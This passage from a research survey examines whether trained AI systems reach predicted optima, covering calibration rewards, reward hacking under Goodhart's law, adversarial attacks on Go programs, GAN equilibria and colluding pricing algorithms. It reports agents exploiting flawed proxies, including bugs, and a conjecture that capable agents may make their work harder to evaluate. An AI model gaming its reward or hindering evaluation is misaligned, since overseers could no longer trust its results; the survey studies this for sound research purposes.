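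The results above are mathematical derivations. For their measurements, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They trained one copy with their reward and another with a reward for correctness only. Neither training run included a penalty for diverging from the reference model, so the formula for penalised rewards does not apply.

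They measured the calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
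| Rewarded for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward reduced calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03, and on mathematics problems by a smaller amount, from 0.26 to 0.10. Accuracy hardly changed in either case. Only the copy trained with the new reward had an incentive to state its confidence accurately, so the comparison is a fairly direct test of whether behaviour shifts when the optimum does.

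Damani and colleagues also prompted the model trained with the new reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Giving the same prompt to the model rewarded only for correctness reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34, while removing the analysis from the model trained with the new reward raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09. The reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement.

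The copy rewarded for correctness seems to have claimed near-certainty almost every time. Its calibration error of 0.37 equals its error rate, as it would for a model that always stated 100%, and its confidence was unrelated to whether its answers were right. The optimum does not predict this, because a reward for correctness is the same whatever confidence the model states. The overconfidence must have another source, such as the original model, which was already very overconfident.

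A calibration error of 0.03 is also weak evidence that the model reached the optimum. A model that stated 62% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error close to 0 on HotpotQA, because it would be right about 62% of the time. Its average Brier score would be about 0.24, compared with the trained model's 0.21. The trained model had therefore learned to distinguish its better answers from its worse ones, but only modestly. We don't know how much better it could have done with the information it had.

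On the six other datasets, the calibration error was still 0.21, roughly half what it was before training. Damani and colleagues also had the model answer the same question several times and added up its confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 1. It was close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar data. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the combination of correctness and Brier score but also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

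## Experiments on the exploitation of flawed rewards

A call centre that pays its operators for keeping calls short may get better service at first, because the operators waste less time. If the bonus is large enough, some will start hanging up on customers with difficult problems. Call length is a proxy reward, a measurable reward that stands in for what the manager wants. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy.

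Applied to trained AI systems, the law becomes an optimality prediction that the true reward should rise at first and eventually fall as training raises a proxy reward.

The weakest version of this prediction, that some exploitation will occur, has held up well. Wang and Huang wrote in March 2026 that researchers were still documenting flattery, padded answers and other exploits in state-of-the-art systems. It is much harder to predict which flaw a system will exploit, how much optimisation it takes before the true reward falls, and how far it falls. The experiments below date from 2022 to 2024, so their numbers come from models much weaker than current ones.

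### When a higher proxy reward can mean a worse result

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a safe proxy. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that switching from one policy to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy can never lower the true reward.

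Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who cares equally about all three. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom seems to fix this, because if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a higher proxy reward never means fewer clean rooms.

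But the fix fails once policies can be random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The attic-only policy scores higher on the proxy, 1 to 0.9, but the owner gets only 1 clean room from it, compared with 1.9 on average from the other.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Over all policies, including randomized ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Suppose the proxy is x and the true reward is x + y, where x and y are two of these frequencies. Raising x by 1 and lowering y by 2 raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true reward by 1. When neither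 condition holds, some small change in the frequencies can always raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Such changes remain possible even among only near-optimal policies, or only policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given situation.

A second, more encouraging theorem stated that any finite set of policies, such as all those that never choose actions at random, allows an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this theorem needs the extra condition that the policies' action frequencies, with later actions discounted, do not all lie on a single line. Without it, the theorem fails for a set of just two policies, A and B. If A earns more true reward than B, a proxy that ranks A higher is equivalent to the true reward, one that ranks B higher is hackable, and one that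 ranks them equally is constant. The correction is minor, because most sets of policies meet the condition. The first theorem, about all policies, still holds, and the 2026 paper derives it again from a more general result that also covers errors in an agent's model of its environment.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is a weak basis for predicting what training will do. A robot that starts by cleaning nothing and trains on the attic-and-bedroom proxy will probably learn to clean both rooms, which benefits the owner even though the proxy is hackable. A policy that includes cleaning the kitchen would be better for the owner but score worse on the proxy, and training gives the robot no reason to try it. Researchers have to run experiments to find out how often optimising a hackable proxy does harm.

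### How often the true reward falls

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the predicted rise and fall in thousands of small environments, including grids, grids with a cliff, branching trees and environments with random transitions. For each environment, they drew a true reward and another reward at random, then mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies.

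The researchers calculated policies instead of training them, so poor exploration could not affect the results. They raised the optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the policy favoured high proxy reward, through 27 levels, ending close to the optimum. They collected 30,400 data points. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell as the pressure increased.

The prediction that optimising a flawed proxy eventually lowers the true reward therefore failed in about four out of five cases in this sample. We can't infer from this how often it would fail for real systems, because engineers do not choose rewards at random, and because Karwowski and colleagues counted any fall in the true reward, however small.

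Their explanation of when the fall occurs is more useful than the percentage. Suppose x is the increase in a robot's cleaning since the start, and y is the increase in its noise. The designer's sensor counts noise as work, so the proxy reward is 2x + y, while the true reward is 2x − y. The robot can raise x by at most 1 and y by at most 2.

The proxy increases fastest when x and y rise in the ratio 2 to 1. When x reaches its limit of 1, y is 0.5, the proxy is 2.5 and the true reward is 1.5. From then on, the robot can raise the proxy only by making more noise. When y reaches 2, the proxy is 4 and the true reward is back to 0.

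So the fall begins when the policy runs into a limit and has to change direction. Whether the new direction is harmful depends on the rewards and the limit. If the noise limit had been 0.5, the true reward would never have fallen. This account implies falls should be less likely when the proxy and the true reward point in similar directions, and more likely as optimisation continues, because the policy runs into more limits. Karwowski and colleagues also found that the falls were less severe when agents cared less about future reward.

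They used the account to derive a rule for when to stop optimising the proxy. The rule requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, with each treated as a direction in the space of action frequencies. The optimiser should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector. In the robot example, the proxy is (2, 1) and the true reward is (2, −1), so θ is about 53° and sin θ is 0.8. The proxy's vector is about 2.24 long, so the threshold is about 1.79. While the robot is increasing both cleaning and noise, the proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance. Once only noise can increase, it gains 1, so the rule stops the robot exactly when the true reward is highest.

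The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it also reduced the reward by an average of 10% to 44%, depending on the size and type of environment. This loss arises because the rule guards against a fall in every possible true reward within the angle θ, and most of those rewards would have kept rising. An engineer would also need to know θ, and could estimate it by having experts judge the true reward of some sample behaviour.

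### Predicting which qualities an agent will neglect

Wang and Huang's finite-evaluation model is meant to predict what kind of exploitation will occur. In the model, an agent divides its effort among several qualities, only some of which the evaluation covers. Suppose a chatbot's designer cares equally about how pleasant, accurate and brief its answers are. The evaluation gives pleasantness a weight of 10 and accuracy a weight of 1.2, and ignores brevity. The effort budget is 3, each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, and λ, the strength of the evaluation's influence on behaviour, is 0.5.

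The agent's effective weight on a scored quality is the average of the evaluation's weight and the designer's. Its weight on brevity, which the evaluation doesn't score, is half the designer's. When the return on each quality is proportional to the square root of the effort spent on it, the best split allocates effort in proportion to the square of each quality's effective weight.

| Quality | Designer's weight | Evaluation's weight | Agent's effective weight | Ideal effort | Agent's effort |
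|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 1 | 2.86 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Brevity | 1 | none | 0.5 | 1 | 0.02 |

The sum of the three qualities, which is what the designer wants, falls from 3 to about 2.18. The agent neglects the quality that the evaluation does not measure, as Wang and Huang's main proposition predicts.

The result for accuracy, however, contradicts one of their corollaries. Under Corollary 1(b), the agent spends more than the ideal effort on any quality that the evaluation weights more heavily than the designer does. The evaluation gives accuracy a weight of 1.2 and the designer gives it 1, yet accuracy gets about a ninth of its ideal effort. The corollary doesn't account for qualities competing for a fixed budget. The reward for pleasantness is so large that the agent shifts effort away from accuracy, even though accuracy is over-rewarded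 too.

The right condition compares a quality's distortion index with the value of extra effort. The distortion index D is the agent's effective weight divided by the designer's. Let μ* be how much the agent's objective would gain per unit of extra budget, and μ^FB how much the designer's objective would gain under the ideal split. The agent over-supplies a quality when

D > μ*/μ^FB.

In the example, μ* is about 1.63 and μ^FB is 0.5, so the agent spends more than the ideal effort on a quality only if its index D exceeds about 3.25. D is 5.5 for pleasantness and 1.1 for accuracy. The evaluation's weight on accuracy would have to rise above about 6.8 for accuracy to pass that threshold.

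Corollary 1(c), which states that under-rewarded qualities get too little effort, fails for the same reason. If the evaluation scored only pleasantness, with a weight of 0.8, pleasantness would be under-rewarded but would get 1.85 units of effort instead of 1. The main proposition is unaffected, because qualities that the evaluation ignores always have the lowest index, and the agent could not over-supply them without over-supplying everything and exceeding its budget.

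An engineer therefore has to solve for the whole allocation to predict what happens to a scored quality. Wang and Huang point out that much of the input for this is available before deployment. Engineers can calculate how strongly a reward model responds to each quality and ask experts how much each one matters.

The remaining input, λ, has to be estimated from behaviour, by comparing what the agent does with and without evaluation. Its value greatly affects the predicted efforts. If λ were 0.1 in the example, the three efforts would be about 1.98, 0.57 and 0.45. A fair test would therefore estimate λ on some tasks and predict the results on others.

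The analyst also chooses how many qualities to count. Wang and Huang correctly reply that the agent neglects unscored qualities however the analyst divides them, but the division changes the predicted amounts. If the analyst split brevity into two qualities, short sentences and few sentences, each with a weight of 1, the ideal share of effort on unscored qualities would rise from a third to a half. To make a numerical prediction, the analyst has to fix the list of qualities before measuring anything.

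Wang and Huang ran no experiments. They cite flattery as a pattern that matches their theory, but researchers had documented it before the theory existed. They also make the new prediction that giving the same model more tools will lower its quality in the respects that the evaluation does not cover. Tools interact, so the number of things that can go wrong grows with the number of pairs of tools. If every tool and every pair adds one quality to evaluate, 4 tools give 10 qualities and 20 tools give 210. An evaluation that covers two qualities per tool would cover 80% of them with 4 tools, but only 19% with 20.

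This argument shows that coverage will fall unless spending on evaluation grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang add that distortion will therefore get worse, citing their main proposition. But that proposition does not compare systems with different coverage, and in the square-root model the distortion can shrink. Suppose all scored qualities have a weight of 10, the designer weights every quality at 1, and λ is 0.5. An unscored quality then gets about 1% of its ideal effort with 4 tools and about 4% with 20. If the evaluation scores nothing, the agent's weights are all half the designer's, so it splits its effort ideally.

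The prediction could still come true. With a fixed budget, each unscored quality gets less effort in absolute terms as the number of qualities grows. But this would also happen with an agent that weighted the qualities exactly as the designer does. To show that the evaluation causes the drop in effort, an experiment that adds tools would need a comparison model that had not been trained on the evaluation. The worry has some informal support. Wang and Huang quote a former leader of the Qwen language model team, who wrote in 2026 that reward hacking becomes much more dangerous once a model has useful tools.

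### Predicting where the true reward peaks

Predicting when the true reward will start to fall requires measuring it many times during optimisation, which is too expensive with human raters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold model". They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's choices between pairs of answers.

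They then optimised a language model from the GPT-3 series against each proxy, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, and recorded the gold model's score. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generated n answers and they kept the one with the highest proxy score.

The gold score usually rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that they could describe the gold score with simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The formulas are

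best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy reward model.

For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the peak would be a score of 1 at d = 2. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d = 2 corresponds to choosing the best of about 148 answers. The score would fall to 0.95 at n = 1,000 and to 0.66 at n = 60,000.

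Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. They then ran an experiment with n up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the gold scores well. It had therefore predicted in advance how far the true reward would fall.

The values of α and β also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak score for different sizes. Larger proxies and more training data both led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

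However, Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted best, rather than by deriving the behaviour from an objective. The reward does not determine α or β in advance, so engineers have to measure them on similar reward models first. Gao and colleagues also failed to find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, even though the optimiser directly raises it.

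*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the true reward. Correcting for the length of answers did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

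#### What causes the fall

One simple explanation is that the proxy equals the true reward plus independent random errors, so choosing answers with high proxy scores partly selects for positive errors. If the true reward and the errors are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings only half a point of true reward on average. In this model, however, the average true reward never falls as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so noise of this kind cannot be the whole explanation.

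They suspect that most of the fall came from answers unlike the proxy's training data. If longer answers are always better in that data, a reward model may learn to reward length without limit. The optimised policy then produces answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

Gao and colleagues also tested the usual remedy, a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. The penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given divergence but did not improve its gold score. Its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

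Before the score peaked, reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model in KL divergence than best-of-n did. KL divergence is therefore not a universal measure of optimisation. An engineer who found the distance at which the score peaks under best-of-n could not use it to decide when to stop reinforcement learning.

The formula for reinforcement learning also implies that collecting fresh ratings should help. If engineers use them to retrain the reward model k times at equal intervals along the way, and α and β stay the same, the final gold score should rise by βd log k. Gao and colleagues left this for future work. They expect the formula to fail when the intervals are very short.

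All of these results measure agreement with the gold model, which has its own errors. If human raters prefer answers that merely look correct, a policy could match their votes perfectly and still fail to do what people want, and the experiment could not detect this.

### Measuring the risk of extreme errors

Gao and colleagues needed data from earlier optimisation runs to make their predictions, but engineers would prefer to inspect a reward model before using it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) identifies one property that engineers could check, which is how quickly errors in the reward become rarer as their size increases.

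Errors are heavy-tailed if extremely large ones, though rare, are not rare enough. Suppose the chance that the reference model writes an answer with a reward above r is 1/r², and that these high rewards are entirely errors. About one answer in a trillion then has a reward above a million. Consider a policy that gives such answers 0.1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its average reward is at least about 1,000 higher, but its KL divergence is only about

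0.001 × log(0.001/10^−12) ≈ 0.02.

Almost any ordinary penalty is too weak to discourage this policy. Its answers are no better than the reference model's, because 99.9% of them are unchanged and the rest are errors. If the policy uses still rarer answers, its average reward can grow without limit while its divergence from the reference model shrinks towards zero. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

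The penalty works much better if the errors are light-tailed. If they followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the probability of a reward above a million would be roughly e^(−500,000,000,000). A policy that gave such answers 0.1% of the time would have a divergence of about 500 million, so the penalty would easily outweigh the gain. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light-tailed errors, weakening the penalty lets the optimal policy achieve arbitrarily high true utility.

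Kwa and colleagues adapted an optimisation method to search for extreme rewards in existing reward models. Their results were consistent with light tails, which suggests that catastrophic Goodhart was unlikely with those models. They caution that heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world, so future sources of reward may also be heavy-tailed.

Light tails do not guarantee that the true reward will keep rising during training. Gold scores fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, whose proxies were also learned reward models. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes the optimum of a penalised reward, because Gao and colleagues mostly trained without an explicit penalty and measured policies before they reached an optimum. An engineer who finds light tails has ruled out one cause of failure but still needs to check the true reward as training continues.

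### Sudden changes in behaviour

The curves that Gao and colleagues measured are smooth, which makes them easier to extrapolate. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that the true reward can also fall abruptly. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks, trained agents with networks of different sizes on each proxy, and measured how the true reward changed with network size. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

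| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Covid response | Too little weight on health | No | No |
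| Covid response | Political costs left out | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Atari game | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk instead of the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

The proxy based on average speed shows which parts of the outcome an analyst could have predicted. The agent controlled a car trying to join a motorway. Agents with smaller networks merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road, which kept the other cars moving quickly but meant that the stopped car's passengers never arrived.

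A calculation would have revealed this exploit before any training. Suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway, travelling at 30 metres per second, and letting one more car in would slow all 21 to 25. If that car stops instead, the average speed of the 21 cars is 20 × 30/21, or about 28.6, so stopping scores higher on the proxy. But the calculation does not show how large a network must be to learn this, and for smaller networks the optimum gave the wrong prediction.

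Other exploits depend on details, such as software bugs, that nobody would think to include in such a calculation. In the Atari game, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Most of the larger agents flew more skilfully and scored more points in the real game. Some agents instead earned a high proxy reward by finding a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level while time passed.

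Whether a proxy causes harm also depends on what counts as the true reward. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they took the true reward to be the cost of treatment for a patient with little money. A patient who cared only about health would consider the same behaviour an improvement. Anyone who predicts that a proxy will cause harm therefore has to specify both the proxy and the true reward in advance.

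Pan and colleagues varied other resources too, with mixed results. Giving the traffic agent finer control over its acceleration lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More frequent testing for infections slightly lowered the true reward in the Covid task. In the Atari game, with a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement, the true reward did not fall as networks grew, but it rose and then fell with longer training. The effect of more optimisation on the true reward can therefore depend on whether it comes from a larger network or from more training.

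Larger models do not always exploit a reward more. When Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model, and the difference between the proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. However, they tried only two sizes, and both models had already learned to write before reinforcement learning began, whereas the size of Pan and colleagues' networks could determine whether an agent learned a complicated strategy at all.

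A strong correlation between the proxy and the true reward offered limited protection against exploitation. In most of Pan and colleagues' tasks, the two were positively correlated even under policies that exploited the proxy. The correlation was still informative, since the most closely correlated pairs showed no exploitation and the negatively correlated pair showed the most. But it is measured on behaviour the policy already produces, so it may not hold when that behaviour suddenly changes.

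Pan and colleagues also tried to identify harmful policies by how much their actions differed from those of a trusted policy. They measured how often a detector rated a random harmful policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one; guessing would score 50%. Each of the three detectors they reported scored between 88% and 89% on its best task but below 60% on at least one other.

They conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety, because performance before a sudden change gives little warning of it. Gao and colleagues similarly caution that their own smooth curves might break down once policies can deliberately manipulate a reward model. Wang and Huang conjecture that, above some level of capability, an agent would put some of its effort into making its work harder to evaluate. They have not proved that this threshold exists, and their model does not predict where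 it would be for any particular system.

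## Games and markets with a known equilibrium

In most of the experiments on flawed rewards, the scoring rule stayed the same while the policy changed. When two systems train against each other, the best policy for one changes as the other learns. Researchers therefore predict an equilibrium instead of a single optimum. In some games and simulated markets, they can check whether training reaches it.

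In a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by changing only its own policy. In the game of matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. One player wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 to the other if they differ. The only equilibrium is for each player to show heads with probability 1/2.

A policy's exploitability is how much more than the equilibrium payoff an opponent can win by playing the best response to that policy. The equilibrium payoff in matching pennies is 0. If the matcher shows heads 60% of the time, the mismatcher can always show tails and win 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per round on average. If the matcher shows heads half the time, its exploitability is 0.

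Matching pennies is zero-sum: one player's gain is the other's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same payoffs and every equilibrium policy has an exploitability of 0, so it hardly matters which equilibrium training reaches, though it can matter a great deal in other games.

### Circling an equilibrium

Suppose both players in matching pennies learn by adjusting their probability of showing heads. Let x be how far the matcher's probability is above one half, and y how far the mismatcher's is. The matcher's average winnings are 4xy, so it changes x at a rate of 4y, while the mismatcher changes y at a rate of −4x. The squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², then changes at a rate of

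2x × 4y + 2y × (−4x) = 0.

The players therefore circle the equilibrium forever without getting closer. Each shows heads half the time over a full circle, so their average play is exactly the equilibrium. But at any one moment a player may be far from it. A matcher with x = 0.3 shows heads 80% of the time, and an opponent who knew this could win 0.6 per round.

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves a similar result for a broad family of learning rules in two-player zero-sum games that have an equilibrium where every action has some chance of being played. From almost any starting point, the learners return infinitely often to points arbitrarily close to where they began, so they never settle. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) likens the distance from the equilibrium to the energy of a physical system, which stays constant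 as the system moves.

These theorems assume that learning is continuous, but real training happens in discrete steps. If both players in matching pennies update at the same time with step size s, each step multiplies x² + y², their squared distance from the equilibrium, by 1 + 16s², so they spiral outwards. With s = 0.01, their distance from the equilibrium doubles in about 870 steps.

Anyone who claims that learners "converge to equilibrium" therefore has to specify whether their final policies or their average play converges. Engineers usually deploy the final policy. They could instead save many versions during training and pick one at random for each round, which in this example would reproduce the average play.

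### Go programs that beat every human

Go is a zero-sum game with no hidden information, and it has an equilibrium. If the players swapped colours after every game, nobody could win more than half the games on average against an equilibrium player. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Idealised forms of this method, called self-play, provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which gives some reason to expect a program this strong to be hard to exploit.

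*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this by freezing KataGo and training other programs, called adversaries, to beat it. An adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its moves but could not see its parameters. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. The researchers started with weaker versions of KataGo and gradually moved to stronger ones to make learning possible.

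Wang and colleagues' first successful adversary was trained with 0.13% of KataGo's training budget and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. They then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions and trained another adversary. This one got KataGo to leave a large ring-shaped group of stones open to capture. It was trained with less than 14% of KataGo's training compute and won more than 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of the time.

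The adversaries beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but they lose to human amateurs. Playing strength therefore does not always predict who will win.

Nobody can calculate KataGo's exploitability exactly, because Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions. A successful adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and a failed search for adversaries would not show that it was low. Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had weaknesses, since perfect play is out of reach in a game this complex, but it was surprising how easily they could find such serious ones.

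#### Attempts to remove the weakness

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already tried one of them, starting a small share of its self-play games from positions like those in the ring attack. In another, the researchers alternately trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary and the adversary to beat the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. They then trained new adversaries against the defended programs. KataGo is superhuman with about 64 visits (search steps) per move.

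| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Inducing KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
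| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

The separately trained adversary used less than 5% as much compute as the program it beat. The remaining defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat that too.

In matching pennies, a strategy that stops working works again later in the cycle, but this did not happen in the nine rounds of attack and defence. The final version of KataGo beat all eight earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games against them. However, it did not generalise from the rings it had seen to slightly different ones, although Tseng and colleagues report that human players find all of these rings about equally easy to defend against.

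They suspect self-play causes the weakness. A program that only plays opponents with the same blind spot gains little from exploring positions that would expose it, so training can get stuck in what they call a local equilibrium. They have not tested this explanation directly, and reached it mainly by elimination after finding the weakness in a different type of network.

These results count against the assumption that self-play gets close to equilibrium. They leave the concept of equilibrium intact, because an equilibrium Go player would resist all of these attacks. They also show why beating humans, or earlier versions of the same program, is poor evidence of low exploitability. To measure exploitability, researchers have to freeze the program and train an opponent specifically to beat it.

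### Image generators that stop somewhere else

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) were a leading method of generating images in the late 2010s. A GAN is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator tries to distinguish them from real ones. At equilibrium in the original theory, the generator matches the distribution of real images exactly, and the discriminator can only guess.

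Training can settle at a fixed point that is not a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the generator has one parameter, x, and the discriminator has one parameter, y. Training lowers these losses:

generator: −x²/2 − xy

discriminator: y² + 3xy.

At x = 0 and y = 0, each network's gradient is zero. But if y stays at 0, the generator's loss is −x²/2, so the generator can lower its loss by moving x in either direction. The point is therefore not a Nash equilibrium.

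Training still settles there, because the discriminator responds. If x rises to 0.1, the discriminator's loss is lowest at y = −0.15. The slope of the generator's loss is then −x − y = 0.05, so the generator lowers x again. Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, give a similar example with three parameters and compare it to a ball that stays in the middle of a saddle because the saddle is rotating.

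They then checked whether this happens in real GANs. They trained two types of GAN on three datasets: numbers from a mixture of two bell curves, handwritten digits and small colour photographs. At the best point in each run, they measured the curvature of each network's loss with the other network held fixed. One direction of downward curvature rules out even a local Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain from a small change. The generator's loss had such a direction in every GAN they examined.

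Most of these points were nevertheless stable when both networks kept learning, and the generators performed well. Berard and colleagues also found signs of rotation around these points, as in matching pennies, but usually with a pull towards them.

*GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) describes a more direct test, which fixes the discriminator of a trained GAN and continues training the generator. If the two networks were at an equilibrium, this could not reduce the generator's loss. In the experiment, the loss fell rapidly and the images completely lost their quality. The generator had been making good images partly because the discriminator kept adapting to it.

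The same paper shows that some GAN games have no Nash equilibrium, so the equilibrium prediction fails for those games however the networks are trained. The original theory assumes that the generator can match the real distribution. An actual network may be unable to do this, so the failure is partly a mistake about the set of possible policies. For the GANs that Berard and colleagues trained, a good equilibrium may have existed that training did not find. One could better predict where training stops from the joint update rule, much as Langlois and Everitt predicted the end points of Sarsa and Q-learning.

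### Pricing programs

The low-price equilibrium in a simulated market is easy to calculate, but it is often not the only one. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. If they set prices only once, the equilibrium price is 1.47, known as the Bertrand–Nash price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93. A firm's profit at these two prices is:

| | Rival charges 1.47 | Rival charges 1.93 |
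|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.368 |
| Firm charges 1.93 | 0.118 | 0.338 |

Charging 1.47 earns a firm more than charging 1.93, whatever the rival does. But if the firms compete repeatedly, each can base its price on the other's past prices. Suppose both charge 1.93 until either undercuts, and then both charge 1.47 forever. With future profits discounted by a factor of 0.95 per period, staying at the high price is worth 0.338/0.05, or about 6.8. Undercutting is worth only 0.368 + 19 × 0.223, or about 4.6, so the high price is also an equilibrium.

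*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated this market with 15 possible prices. Each firm used a Q-learning program that could remember both firms' last prices. The programs could not communicate and started with no information about the market. They gradually explored less, and a session ended when neither program's policy had changed for 100,000 periods. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of learning settings.

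On a scale from 0% at the Bertrand–Nash price to 100% at the monopoly price, average profits were between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings. They were 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

### Collusion or incomplete learning

Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing undercutting. Programs could also charge high prices because they have not learned that undercutting is profitable. An earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak suggests this can happen. Their Q-learning firms raised prices by cutting output, and did so even more when they had no memory and so could not punish rivals.

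Calvano and colleagues checked for this by removing the conditions that make collusion possible. Without memory, the programs earned profits only slightly above what the limited choice of prices would explain. Making the programs less patient also lowered profits, from over 80% on the scale to 16% at a discount factor of 0.35. Profits rose a little at even lower discount factors, contrary to the theory. The researchers think this happened because the discount factor also affects how quickly the programs replace old information.

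They also forced one program to undercut for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and prices usually returned to their earlier level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, this punishment made undercutting unprofitable.

The researchers had each program's complete policy, so they could calculate the best response to it. In their main setting, both programs were playing a best response in about half the sessions. The average loss from not playing a best response was only 0.2% of the payoff. Whether the programs reached equilibrium therefore depends on how much deviation is allowed, and on whether it is measured in profit or in behaviour.

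den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, dispute the interpretation. They reduced the market to the two prices in the table above, which leaves 16 possible policies for each firm, and calculated every equilibrium. They found three:

- Always charge the low price.
- Charge the high price until someone undercuts, then charge the low price forever.
- Charge the high price if both firms charged the same price last time, and the low price otherwise.

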